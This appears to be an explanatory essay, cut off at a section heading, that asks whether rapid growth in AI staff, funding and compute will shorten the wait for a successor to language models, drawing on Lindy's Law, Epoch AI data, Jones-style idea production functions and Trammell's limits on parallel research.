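# Whether more AI researchers, money and compute bring the next AI paradigm sooner

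## The question, and how much larger the field has become

In AI research, a paradigm is a core method that most of the field builds on. The present one is the large language model, a neural network that learns from vast amounts of human text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Some researchers expect language models to develop into general AI, meaning a system that can do nearly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Others think general AI needs a successor paradigm, a core method not yet found or not yet recognised that would replace language models or fundamentally extend them.

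If the second group is right, the date of general AI depends on the date of a discovery. Discoveries of that size have come years or decades apart. AI research now has many times the people, money and computing power ("compute") it had at the time of the earlier ones, which seems a good reason to expect a shorter wait. Whether the wait will be shorter depends on both how much effort the field has and how much of it goes into looking for alternatives to the current method.

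### What would count as a new paradigm

A language model first learns by imitating human text. Developers split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), show the network a passage and have it assign a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token the writer used slightly more probable. After trillions of these corrections, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning, because they all help predict what people write. A later round of training, in which people rate the model's answers, turns it into an assistant.

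Doubters point out that a model trains on thousands of times more words than a person meets in a lifetime, and that its weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so it does not learn on the job the way a new employee does. Rewarding a network for matching human text also seems to do little to push it beyond what humans already know how to write. Some economists who study AI research take the first two objections seriously. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think it plausible that AI systems will get good at tuning existing methods while remaining weaker at major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in new environments. They add that a narrow system optimizing for a benchmark might still find such a breakthrough by accident.

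Not every advance in method is a new paradigm. To show the difference, the blogger Scott Alexander arranges AI systems on a family tree in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). His landmarks are neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with stacked layers) in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots shaped by human ratings in 2022, and models that reason at length before they answer in 2024. Any two current chatbots share a recent ancestor, while a system that needed a new paradigm would branch off further back. Researchers differ on how far back. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his part in deep learning, thinks the field went wrong with language models but expects the first general AI to stay within deep learning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects deep learning to need combining with something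 else, which puts the branch earlier.

Deep learning and the transformer are both paradigms in the sense used here. Deep learning trains networks of many layers on large amounts of data, and the networks learn the relevant features that engineers used to specify by hand. The transformer is a design for such networks that lets each token draw directly on other tokens in the passage and makes good use of chips that do many calculations at once. Most of the field rebuilt its work around each of them within a few years. Better filtering of training text, or a version of the transformer's central calculation that needs less compute, can be worth a great deal of money, but neither is a paradigm because researchers can add them to their existing methods.

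Whether reasoning models count as a new paradigm is disputed. In training, the model writes out a long chain of reasoning on a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematical problem or a program that has to pass tests, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to correct results. This rewards success instead of resemblance to human text, which removes one of the complaints above. It also gives developers a new way to turn compute into better answers. Yet the network is usually still a transformer, it begins as a model that learned by imitation, and its weights still stop changing when training ends. Depending on which of these facts impress them more, people will say either that the successor arrived in 2024 or that the field is still waiting for it.

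### Alexander's argument from waiting times

Alexander disputes a common argument that general AI is too far off to worry about because language models cannot become general AI. He accepts for the sake of argument that they cannot, but denies that general AI must therefore be far off.

Nine years have passed since the transformer. Alexander applies Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a while will probably last about as long again, and so expects an equally large advance in nine more years. The same reasoning gives sixteen years for an advance on the scale of deep learning. He puts the chance of an advance as large as the transformer at 25% within three years, and gives the same chance of one as large as deep learning within five.

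His figures fit a simple formula. If a method appeared T years ago, the probability that its successor comes within the next t years is

t / (T + t).

This result assumes that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the interval between one paradigm and the next. If the T years already elapsed are a fraction u of that interval, the whole interval lasts T/u years, and T/u − T years remain. The remaining time is at most t years exactly when u is at least T/(T + t). Since u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the chance of this is 1 − T/(T + t), or t/(T + t). With T = 9, the chance that the next paradigm arrives is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 9/18, or 50%, within nine.

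The same formula gives an arrival rate, the probability per year that the discovery comes if it has not come already. The rate is 1/(T + t), which is about 11% a year now and will fall to half that if nine more years pass without a successor. Because the rate keeps falling, the distribution has a very long tail. Anyone who accepts a 25% chance within three years must also accept a 25% chance that the wait exceeds 27 years, and a 10% chance that it exceeds 81. Alexander stresses the near end because his opponents ignore it. That is a fair reply to someone who says "far off, so not worth worrying about", but the rule is a weak forecast because it spreads the probability over such a wide range of dates.

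The estimate also depends on when the current paradigm began. If reasoning models count as a new paradigm, T is two years, and the median wait for the next one drops from a decade or more to two years. If deep learning is dated from 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, T is fourteen years instead of sixteen, which hardly changes the estimate. The formula can't determine which starting point is right.

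The argument so far has used only dates. Alexander brings in the number of researchers in an aside, when he considers the worry that the easier ideas are found first and harder ones remain. He replies that fields gain researchers as they age, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. He says AI has gained researchers at a pace unprecedented for a scientific field and will gain more once AI systems themselves contribute. He therefore expects progress to be faster than Lindy's Law predicts and treats the law as an upper bound on the wait. He offers no data for the constant spacing, and the gaps in his own list of landmarks are not constant. The multi-layer perceptron and deep learning are 43 years apart, and the next gaps are seven, five and two years. Shrinking gaps would support his conclusion even more strongly, but such lists fill up with recent items because small advances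 look like landmarks while they are new.

Alexander also argues that a laboratory willing to bet on a method found in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute for a model the size of a human brain. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and they have now done that. He also thinks new paradigms have mattered mainly when scaling the old one stopped improving results, which has not yet happened with language models. If it does, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try the proposals "they already have lying around", and then a return to the old rate of progress.

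Two objections bear on the aside about researchers, and most of the useful evidence concerns one or the other. The first is that difficulty may rise as fast as effort. By Alexander's own account, a growing workforce normally sustains no more than a steady pace of progress, so the growth of AI research shortens the wait only to the extent that it outruns the growth in difficulty, which a headcount cannot show. (Replacing calendar years with accumulated effort in the formula makes this dependence explicit.) The second is that the added effort may not go into looking for alternatives. Alexander comes close to making this objection himself when he writes that frontier laboratories, the handful of companies that build the most capable models, will not risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling continues to work. If so, most of the people they have hired are not searching for a successor, and counting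 them is little help in predicting when one will arrive. He would presumably reply that the proposals already exist, but someone had to produce them, and one of them still has to work.

### People, money and chips

The field has undoubtedly grown, whatever the effect on discovery. Cunningham and colleagues gathered the main estimates in September 2026. Many of these come from Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles public data on the industry. Epoch AI has since published newer numbers, including spending up to the third quarter of 2026 in *Leading AI companies*, and has revised its estimates of chip supply. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a 2025 collection that relies heavily on market-research firms for its staff counts, provides an independent check.

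| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff, frontier laboratories | 2023–2025 | 2–3× | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | to 2025 | 2×, 2.4×, 1.4× | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
| Capital received by OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic | to 2025 | 2.2×, 3.3×, 3.5× | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
| Compute spending, OpenAI and Anthropic | to late 2026 | 3×, 4× | Epoch AI |
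| World AI chip capacity | to 2026 | 3.3× | Cunningham and colleagues |
| New chip capacity added per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of notable models | since 2010 | 4–5× | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Training compute of frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | Epoch AI |

Training compute is the measure with data from before the transformer, which was introduced in 2017. The compute used to train a notable model grew four to five times a year, which amounts to 1,000 to 3,000 times from 2012 to 2017 and a further 16,000 to 78,000 times from 2017 to 2024. Data after 2024 are scarce. The largest known run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These figures cover only the training of individual final models, so they don't measure how many ideas a laboratory can try out.

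Headcount can be only partly compared with 2012 and 2017, because some of today's AI companies did not yet exist. OpenAI began at the end of 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Three researchers wrote the AlexNet paper in 2012, and eight wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Both companies were still small in 2023, when the present boom was under way. The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during the year, and OpenAI from 375 to 770.

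Later counts of OpenAI's staff disagree. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives about 7,400 employees in 2025. A Financial Times report of March 2026, as summarised in Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026), gives about 4,500, with a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. The higher figure comes from market-research firms that do not publish their methods, and the lower figure fits better with the press reports that Epoch AI relies on. The lower figure implies that OpenAI grew twelvefold in three years, slightly more than doubling each year.

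Anthropic has grown faster. Its revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the last twelve months and $1.4 million over the twelve before, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Revenue in the later period was about $35 billion, which implies about 5,300 employees, up from roughly 2,000 a year earlier. By this rough calculation, the workforce grew between two and a half and three times, which is within the range Cunningham and colleagues give for the earlier years, so hiring has not slowed, at least at Anthropic.

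Not all employees are researchers. Epoch AI's *AI lab job postings* found that sales and related roles rose within about a year from 17% to 31% of open positions at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Job postings are an imperfect guide to who works at a company, since one posting may lead to several hires or none. Still, a company that shifts its hiring toward sales adds fewer researchers than its headcount growth suggests. Headcounts are also hard to compare between companies. Epoch AI's *AI companies* explains that OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may not be counted under Google DeepMind. Counting employees at the large labs also leaves out universities and smaller firms, where the next paradigm might just as well emerge.

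Spending has grown faster than staff. Anthropic paid $433 million for compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* noted at the time that OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 was on course to exceed $15 billion, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion.

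A good part of this money has nothing to do with research. Based on the prospectus figures in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, the company's total operating costs (revenue plus operating loss) were about $3.4 billion in 2024, $12.7 billion in 2025 and $17 billion in the first half of 2026. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Answering that many more paying customers takes a great many chips, all of which are included in the spending total.

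World chip capacity is an even looser measure. It exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents (chips converted to a number of Nvidia H100 processors) in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. OpenAI, perhaps the largest user among the frontier laboratories at the end of 2025, has about 1.7 million, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes elsewhere. The growth rate of 3.3 times a year may also be out of date. Quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. If the newer rate holds, growth in total capacity will slow toward 2.5 times a year, because a total eventually grows at the same rate as the additions to it.

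### From money to research effort

Dollars are a poor measure of the field's growth, because their purchasing power changes. The price of computation falls quickly, so four times the spending buys more than four times the computation. Salaries do not fall, and when companies bid against each other for the same researchers, payroll rises even though no more people are working. Epoch AI's company database does not correct even for ordinary inflation.

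What matters for discovery is research effort: the people, the experimental compute (computing power spent on trying out ideas) and the AI labour that go into research, combined into one quantity. Cunningham and colleagues give two ways of measuring how fast it grows. One takes the growth of total research spending and subtracts the growth of input prices. This needs a price index, and they find no ready-made one that fits AI research, precisely because compute gets cheaper and labour does not. The other adds up the growth of the inputs, each weighted by its share of research spending:

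g_R = S_L·g_L + S_E·g_E + S_K·g_K

L stands for human researchers, E for experimental compute, and K for the compute that runs AI systems as research assistants. Each g is a growth rate on a logarithmic scale, and each S is a share of spending. The spending shares can serve as weights if a laboratory divides its money so that the last dollar spent on each input is equally useful. If it doesn't, the shares still show what its managers believe about the value of each input.

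The growth of research effort can be estimated from published figures. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite attributes about a third of the cost of developing models to researchers' salaries. If people therefore get a weight of one third and compute two thirds, with AI labour left out, and staff grow by a factor of 2.5 a year and compute by 3.3, research effort triples each year. The economists use the same rate in their own calibration. More cautious inputs are a factor of 1.7 a year for staff, which is OpenAI's rate in Epoch AI's data, and 2.5 for compute, in line with new chip capacity. Research effort then grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year. Over three years, it grows 27-fold at the first rate and about elevenfold at the second.

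Eleven and 27 are far apart, and both numbers are uncertain. Nobody outside the companies has a yearly series for research spending. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* separates research compute from other costs at three firms, but it cannot isolate Anthropic's staff costs. No company reports its experimental compute year by year, even though experiments used far more of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 than final training runs did, so world chip capacity is used here as a proxy. Both totals also leave out AI labour. That omission mattered little until recently, but it probably now makes both totals too low. Even so, the lower figure implies that research effort more than doubles every year, and only a large error would reduce that to ordinary growth.

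This growth cannot continue for long. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* extrapolated its trends to July 2033, when Anthropic would have 2.4 million employees and would have received $520 trillion in capital, somewhat more than the world's total wealth. OpenAI's 2025 projections, as reported in the same collection, had research compute costs growing more slowly than linearly over the following five years. The slowdown matters for Alexander's aside because his rule puts half of the probability more than nine years out, well after the present growth must slow. By his own reasoning, a field needs a growing workforce just to keep making discoveries at a steady rate, so if the next paradigm has not arrived by the time hiring and chip purchases level off, the argument from the field's size begins to favor a longer wait.

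## What models of idea production predict

Research effort at the frontier laboratories probably more than doubles every year, but the number of discoveries may grow more slowly. Economists relate the two with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and what researchers already know. The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard version in 1995 to allow for a pattern in rich countries, which had been employing more and more researchers without growing any faster. He applied it to the productivity of whole economies. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) notes its later use for computer hardware, agriculture and medicine, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI algorithms.

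### The Jones law

The law is a single line:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the level of technology. In AI, it can be measured as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold by that measure. The left side of the equation is the growth rate of A, so a value of 0.1 means that technology improves by about 10% a year.

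The variable I is research effort, and the constant θ only converts units. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses a model of this family in which new ideas come from capital as well as labor, which suits a field that spends so much on chips.

The law's predictions depend mostly on its exponents, λ and β. Parallel returns, λ, measure how much faster progress goes at a given moment when effort rises. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed. At λ = 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the effort. Rising difficulty, β, measures how much harder progress becomes as past progress accumulates. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. At β = 0, past progress doesn't affect the growth rate. If λ is also 1, the law becomes an earlier model by Paul Romer, in which a larger research sector makes technology grow faster forever.

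Suppose effort grows steadily. Call its growth rate g_I and the growth rate of technology g_A. Each year, growing effort pushes g_A up by a proportion λ·g_I, and growing difficulty pushes it down by a proportion β·g_A. The net change in g_A, as a proportion per year, is therefore

λ·g_I − β·g_A.

When g_A is small this is positive, and progress speeds up. When g_A is large, difficulty grows faster than effort can make up for, and progress slows down. Either way, g_A moves toward the value at which the two effects cancel:

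g_A = (λ/β) · g_I = r · g_I.

The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. For the economy as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ at 3/4 and β at 2.4, so research effort growing 4% a year sustains technological progress of 1.25% a year.

Under this law, if a new paradigm arrives each time A rises by some factor F, the gap between paradigms is ln F / (r·g_I) years. The gap depends on how fast effort grows, not on how large it has become. A field that expands by the same percentage every year therefore gets evenly spaced paradigms, however large it becomes, which is Alexander's claim about ordinary fields. The gaps shrink only if effort grows faster than it used to, and it is not obvious that it does. Training compute for notable models has followed roughly the same trend before and after the transformer. If research effort has too, the law gives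 no reason to expect a shorter wait than last time. Hiring at the frontier laboratories may well have sped up, but confirming this would require a yearly count of researchers going back to 2012.

### A jump in effort

The boom since 2023 may be closer to a one-off jump in effort than to a lasting change in its growth rate. A jump speeds up technology growth immediately, but the effect fades. In a field with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, where effort grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year, technology grows at 10%. If effort suddenly quadruples and then keeps growing at 20%, technology growth immediately rises to 20% a year, because four times the effort doubles the speed. But faster progress also makes difficulty rise faster, so growth falls to about 14% after five years, 12% after ten and 11% after twenty.

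The gain in level does last. In the long run, A is twice what it would have been without the jump (4^r, with r = 0.5). With A growing 10% a year, the field is then about seven years ahead of its old schedule. At the old pace, the field would also have taken about seven years to quadruple its effort. For any positive λ and β, a hiring surge eventually brings discoveries forward by exactly as many years as it brought the hiring forward.

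If effort stays flat after the jump, the decline is steeper. The growth rate of A after t years is then

g_0 / (1 + β·g_0·t),

where g_0 is the growth rate just after the jump. Starting from 20% with β = 1, it halves in five years and goes on falling toward zero. Cunningham and colleagues call this outcome "fizzling out". They distinguish it by how strongly the absolute rate of improvement, dA/dt, responds to A when outside inputs stay fixed. If a 1% increase in A raises dA/dt by less than 1%, growth fades. At exactly 1% it is steady, and above that progress accelerates by itself. In the Jones law the response is 1 − β, so growth fades for any β above zero. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) adds physical capital to a model of this kind and finds the same division: more research raises the level of technology and may speed up growth for a good while, but it leaves the long-run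 growth rate alone.

The temporary effect matters more for predicting when the next paradigm will arrive than it usually does in economics. A boost that takes five or ten years to wear off is minor over the history of an economy, but it lasts about as long as the whole wait for the next paradigm.

### Why more researchers add less than their share

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output, but a research field that doubles its inputs may not double its discoveries, because a second copy of the same result is worth nothing. If two laboratories both discover that the same change makes training more stable, the field has paid twice for one discovery. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes". It becomes more common as a field gets crowded, especially if companies keep their results secret and cannot tell what their rivals have tried.

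Some work also has to happen in order. A team cannot choose its next experiment well until it has seen the result of the last one, and hiring a second team doesn't make a training run finish sooner. Both problems push λ below one.

Headcount can also overstate effort. A laboratory that triples its staff in two years may have to hire people less suited to the work than its first researchers. Erdil and colleagues note that dividing spending by wages may not correct for this, because the latest researcher may be less productive than the average one. Bottlenecks can also limit the effect of adding inputs. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) treats their strength as one of the main determinants of how far AI can speed up a field. (This is Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones.) Bottlenecks can limit the effect of hiring, too. If each new idea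 needs a large experiment, a laboratory that hires researchers without buying chips for them mostly adds to the number of people waiting to run experiments.

The law treats λ as a constant, which is a fair approximation for modest growth in the number of researchers but a risky one for very large growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits the economist Phil Trammell with the argument that λ falls as researchers are added, because a growing research population would presumably divide up the easiest work to split first, leaving work that is harder to share. An estimate of λ from a period when a field doubled in size may therefore be too high for a period when it grows a hundredfold.

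### Why progress gets harder

The usual explanation for β is that researchers find the easy ideas first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where the same rate of progress has required more and more research labor. Existing knowledge can still help researchers find more. The law concerns percentage growth, so when β is between zero and one, each advance makes the next one of equal absolute size easier to find. An equal percentage gain still gets harder, because it is a larger absolute advance each time.

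Samuel Kortum proposed a mechanism for this in a 1997 search model. Each research project is a random draw from a pool of possible techniques, and a draw counts as an invention only if it beats every earlier one. After n draws, each is equally likely to be the best so far, so the nth draw sets a record with probability 1/n. The tenth draw has a one in ten chance and the thousandth has one in a thousand. The odds fall because the best technique so far gets harder to beat, even if the researchers are just as capable and the pool is just as good.

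The same reasoning gives the odds for a whole program of research. If a field has made n draws, the probability that the next m include a record is

m / (n + m).

To have an even chance, the field must make as many more draws as it has already made. Alexander's waiting times come from the same formula, with years in place of research attempts.

Kortum wanted to explain why the rate of patenting in the United States had stayed roughly flat while research employment and productivity both grew, a puzzle described in an earlier working paper, *A Model of Research Patenting and Productivity Growth*. In the search model, records per year equal new draws divided by all draws so far, which is the growth rate of total draws. A research sector that expands steadily therefore produces a constant number of inventions a year. Productivity can still rise steadily, provided each invention is a percentage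 improvement on the technique it replaces.

The size of the improvements depends on the pool of techniques. Suppose the share of techniques with quality above x falls as x^(−α). This is a Pareto distribution, in which very good techniques are rare but never run out. The best of N draws then has a quality of about N^(1/α). If A is that quality and research effort is the number of draws per year, this gives the Jones law with λ = 1 and β = α, so difficulty rises faster when excellent techniques are scarcer. Kortum showed that steady growth in research brings steady growth in productivity only if the top of the pool has roughly this shape. If the share of excellent techniques falls faster than in a Pareto distribution, progress slows even when effort grows exponentially.

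A new paradigm has to beat the current method by a wide margin, because few people will rebuild their work for a gain of 2%. If the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution with exponent α, finding a technique F times better than the best one takes, on average, F^α times as many draws as finding one that is barely better. With α = 2, a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many draws. So the number of minor advances in AI can grow rapidly while the next major one is still a long way off.

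The search model assumes random draws from the whole pool of ideas, but AI researchers choose their projects, so a thousand adjustments to the transformer don't amount to a thousand draws from everything that might replace it. The pool can also change as hardware improves. Researchers already had the idea of networks with many layers in 1990, but it worked poorly on the computers of the time and very well on those of 2012.

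Benjamin Jones gives a different reason for rising difficulty, which he calls the burden of knowledge. The more a field has discovered, the longer a newcomer must study to reach its frontier. Researchers can train for longer, which leaves fewer years for original work, or they can learn a narrower area and depend on colleagues for the rest. Jones found in American patent records that inventors were becoming older at their first patent, more specialized and more likely to work in teams. On this account, each person contributes less as A rises, which appears in the Jones law as a larger β.

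The burden could make a new paradigm harder to find, because an idea that joins distant areas is harder to come by when nobody knows more than one of them well. But a new paradigm also reduces the burden by making much of the old knowledge unnecessary. Deep learning, for example, let newcomers skip the hand-designed features that an earlier generation had spent years learning to build. So ideas may get harder to find within a paradigm and easier when the next one begins, which a single constant β cannot represent.

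### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

Under the Jones law, a field can reach any rate of progress with enough effort, however low λ is. At λ = 0.5, for example, going a hundred times faster takes ten thousand times the effort. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the related point that diminishing returns alone can never stop technology from rising in standard models, because these models treat diminishing returns the same way at every scale.

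In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that unlimited R&D speed is implausible. The report presents the argument of his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. He gives the example of engineers trying to lower production costs at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but until they have one, adding engineers cannot eliminate the wait.

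He therefore adds another quantity to the law, parallelization technology. It covers whatever lets people divide research into useful pieces, carry them out at the same time and put the results together again. Effective research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw effort or the technology for using it. If P is the most effort a field can put to use with its present tools, a simple way to write this is

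(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · A^(−β) · min(I, P)^λ.

The ceiling P has no effect while I is below it. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, could make good use of 1,500, and hires until it has 4,000. With λ = 0.5 and no ceiling, it would progress twice as fast. With the ceiling, effective effort rises by only half and speed by 22%, and the last 2,500 people add nothing until the laboratory finds better ways to organize the work. A real ceiling would be less abrupt, but the benefit of a sudden rise in headcount would still depend at first on how far I was below P, and afterward on how fast P rises.

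Trammell mainly considers what happens once AI systems can do all of AI research. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. The conventional test of whether this loop accelerates is whether algorithms have historically improved faster than the research effort behind them. Trammell's central result is that passing this test no longer guarantees acceleration, because the outcome also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as quickly as effective research inputs, the conventional conclusion stands. If it improves more slowly than those inputs but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates without limit, though later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.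 If algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs, the loop does not take off on fixed inputs, with or without a ceiling.

Trammell argues that no number of chips could try everything. A model with ten trillion weights, each allowed only two values, has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and he finds two obstacles to doing this in parallel. First, experiments have serial depth, meaning that many computations must wait for earlier ones. More compute allows more experiments to run at once, but only faster chips or a similar advance can shorten each one. Second, a million researchers are useful only if they can coordinate by making plans that don't overlap, learning from one another's results and fitting their work together. *The Dynamics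 of Intelligence Explosions* likewise considers it very unlikely that anyone can cut the time between generations of a technology to nearly zero. Some of the cycles it examines take months, and designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades.

AI researchers might be much easier to coordinate than human ones, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records instantly. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling in one large, perhaps very large, step. He also lists ways automated research could speed up without more researchers, such as better judgment in each copy. But AI researchers are currently less diverse than human ones, because copies of one model share their biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Shared biases matter especially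 in a search for alternatives, because researchers with the same blind spot will all miss the same idea.

It is less clear how much of this applies to today's human workforce. Trammell thinks the ability to work in parallel has historically kept up well enough that a lack of research inputs was the more important constraint. But economy-wide research effort grew by about 4% a year over most of the last century, and AI research at the frontier laboratories is growing many times faster. Organizations that double in size every year have little time to learn how to use the people they have. Nobody knows whether they have reached the ceiling, because nobody has measured it. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and observing when additional agents start to duplicate work. His paper also suggests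 checking whether past improvements depend on one another. If they do, researchers probably had to find them in sequence, and if not, researchers could have found them all at once.

### From smooth progress to a single discovery

All of these equations except Kortum's describe technology as a quantity that rises smoothly, but a paradigm arrives on a particular date rather than by degrees. Progress can jump even in a narrow area. Erdil and colleagues trace the efficiency of Stockfish, a free chess program, from 2013 to 2024. Efficiency improved in many small steps for most of that time, but leapt in 2020, when the program's developers introduced neural networks. To model this, the researchers needed a random process with a drift, small fluctuations and a separate term for jumps. A smooth curve fitted to the years before 2020 would have predicted the pace of ordinary improvement quite well,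 but not when the leap would come.

A forecast of the next paradigm therefore needs an arrival rate that depends on effort. One tradition models research as testing a list of candidate approaches. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) assumes many possible approaches to a problem, each with a low chance of success, and examines how cost and expected time vary with the way a manager schedules them. Suppose each approach works with probability 2%, independently of the others, and takes a year to test. Testing one at a time, success takes 50 years on average. With ten at a time it takes about five and a half years, with a hundred about fourteen months, and with a thousand barely over a year. The first tenfold increase in effort cuts the expected time about ninefold, while the last saves less than two months because more money doesn't shorten a test. The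 expected cost also rises, from 50 tests when they are run one at a time to about 115 with a hundred at a time and 1,000 with a thousand.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) model research as a search through ranked candidates. A scientist or an AI system estimates each candidate's chance of success, then tests the most promising first and stops at the first success or when no remaining candidate is worth testing. The chance of success falls with each failure because the most promising candidates are tested first. Better predictions put the right candidate nearer the top and shorten the search, provided there is enough capacity for testing. Testing in parallel saves time but gives up the chance to stop early. Faster tests benefit a search in series more, so a research system can settle into either slow tests run in parallel or fast tests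 run in series.

Both models start with a list of candidates to test. Agrawal and colleagues restrict theirs to design spaces that are typically fixed, such as molecules or lines of code. If the successor to language models is already among the proposals in the literature, the models apply, and more experimental compute should bring it sooner, until the limit is how long a single serious test takes. That may be a long time, because some methods prove useful only at large scale. If nobody has thought of the successor yet, testing the list faster doesn't help, and how soon it arrives depends on how many people are thinking about ideas that aren't on the list.

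### How long the wait could be

The following example puts the pieces together. It is an illustration with invented inputs and comes from no published study. Suppose research effort has grown at a continuous rate g during the T = 9 years since the transformer and continues to do so. Effective effort is I^λ, which grows at the rate λg. Setting today's level to 1, the effective effort of the last T years adds up to

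(1 − e^(−λgT)) / (λg),

and that of the next t years to

(e^(λgt) − 1) / (λg).

Suppose also that the next insight needs k times the effective effort of the last nine years. Setting the second sum equal to k times the first and solving for t gives the wait:

t = ln(1 + k(1 − e^(−λgT))) / (λg).

With g = 0.2, which is growth of about 22% a year, the results are as follows.

| Growth of effort | λ | k | Wait in years |
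|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| g = 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.7 |
| g = 0.2 | 1 | 6.05 | 9.0 |
| g = 0.2 | 0.5 | 6.05 | 15.2 |
| none | any | 1 | 9.0 |
| none | any | 6.05 | 54 |

The three-year result assumes that the remaining work is no more than the field has done since 2017. Because the field is growing, it does as much in the next three years as it did in the last nine. Allowing for duplication and waiting, represented by λ = 0.5, lengthens the estimate to 4.7 years.

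Rising difficulty matters more. Effort grew by a factor of e^1.8, or about 6.05, over the nine years. If the work required has grown by the same factor, the extra effort doesn't shorten the wait, and the next paradigm takes another nine years, the same even spacing as under the Jones law.

The waits are longest if effort aimed at alternatives does not grow. The wait is then 9k years, regardless of total headcount. With k = 1 it is nine years, three times as long as in the first row, and the two cases differ only in what the additional people work on.

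Nobody knows k, which depends on how hard the next paradigm is and how much of the work is already done. One way to handle this uncertainty is to apply Alexander's rule to effort instead of years. The probability that k is at most x is then x/(1 + x), so there is a 50% chance that k is at most 1. With g = 0.2 and λ = 1, the chance of a successor reaches 25% after 1.2 years, 50% after 3.0, 75% after 6.3 and 90% after 10.7. In the calendar version, it reaches the same levels after 3, 9, 27 and 81 years. Growing effort thus shortens the longer waits by a much larger factor than the shorter ones. But the later figures assume a decade of uninterrupted growth, and they move back toward the calendar version if hiring and chip purchases level off first.

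A growth rate of 22% is low compared with the doubling or tripling at the frontier laboratories. With g = 0.8 and k = 1, the wait is under a year at λ = 1 and 1.7 years at λ = 0.5. These estimates can be checked against the past. If effort has grown at g = 0.2 since 2012 and λ = 1, the field has put eight times as much effective effort into the nine years since the transformer as it put into the five years between AlexNet and the transformer. With the same growth rate and λ = 0.5, the ratio is almost four, and with g = 0.8 and λ = 1 it is more than a thousand. People who count reasoning models as a new paradigm can reply that this effort produced one in 2024. Otherwise, the most likely explanations for the lack of a new paradigm are that the next step is much harder than the last one or that most of the added effort has gone into something other than looking for it.

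## Measured returns to research effort

The last examples used invented values of λ and β, but economists have tried to measure the real ones, mostly in fields with longer records than AI. The best-known attempt is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They divide the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it and call the result research productivity. It stays constant if the same number of researchers can keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year. They found that research productivity was falling in almost every case they studied.

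### Chips, crops and medicine

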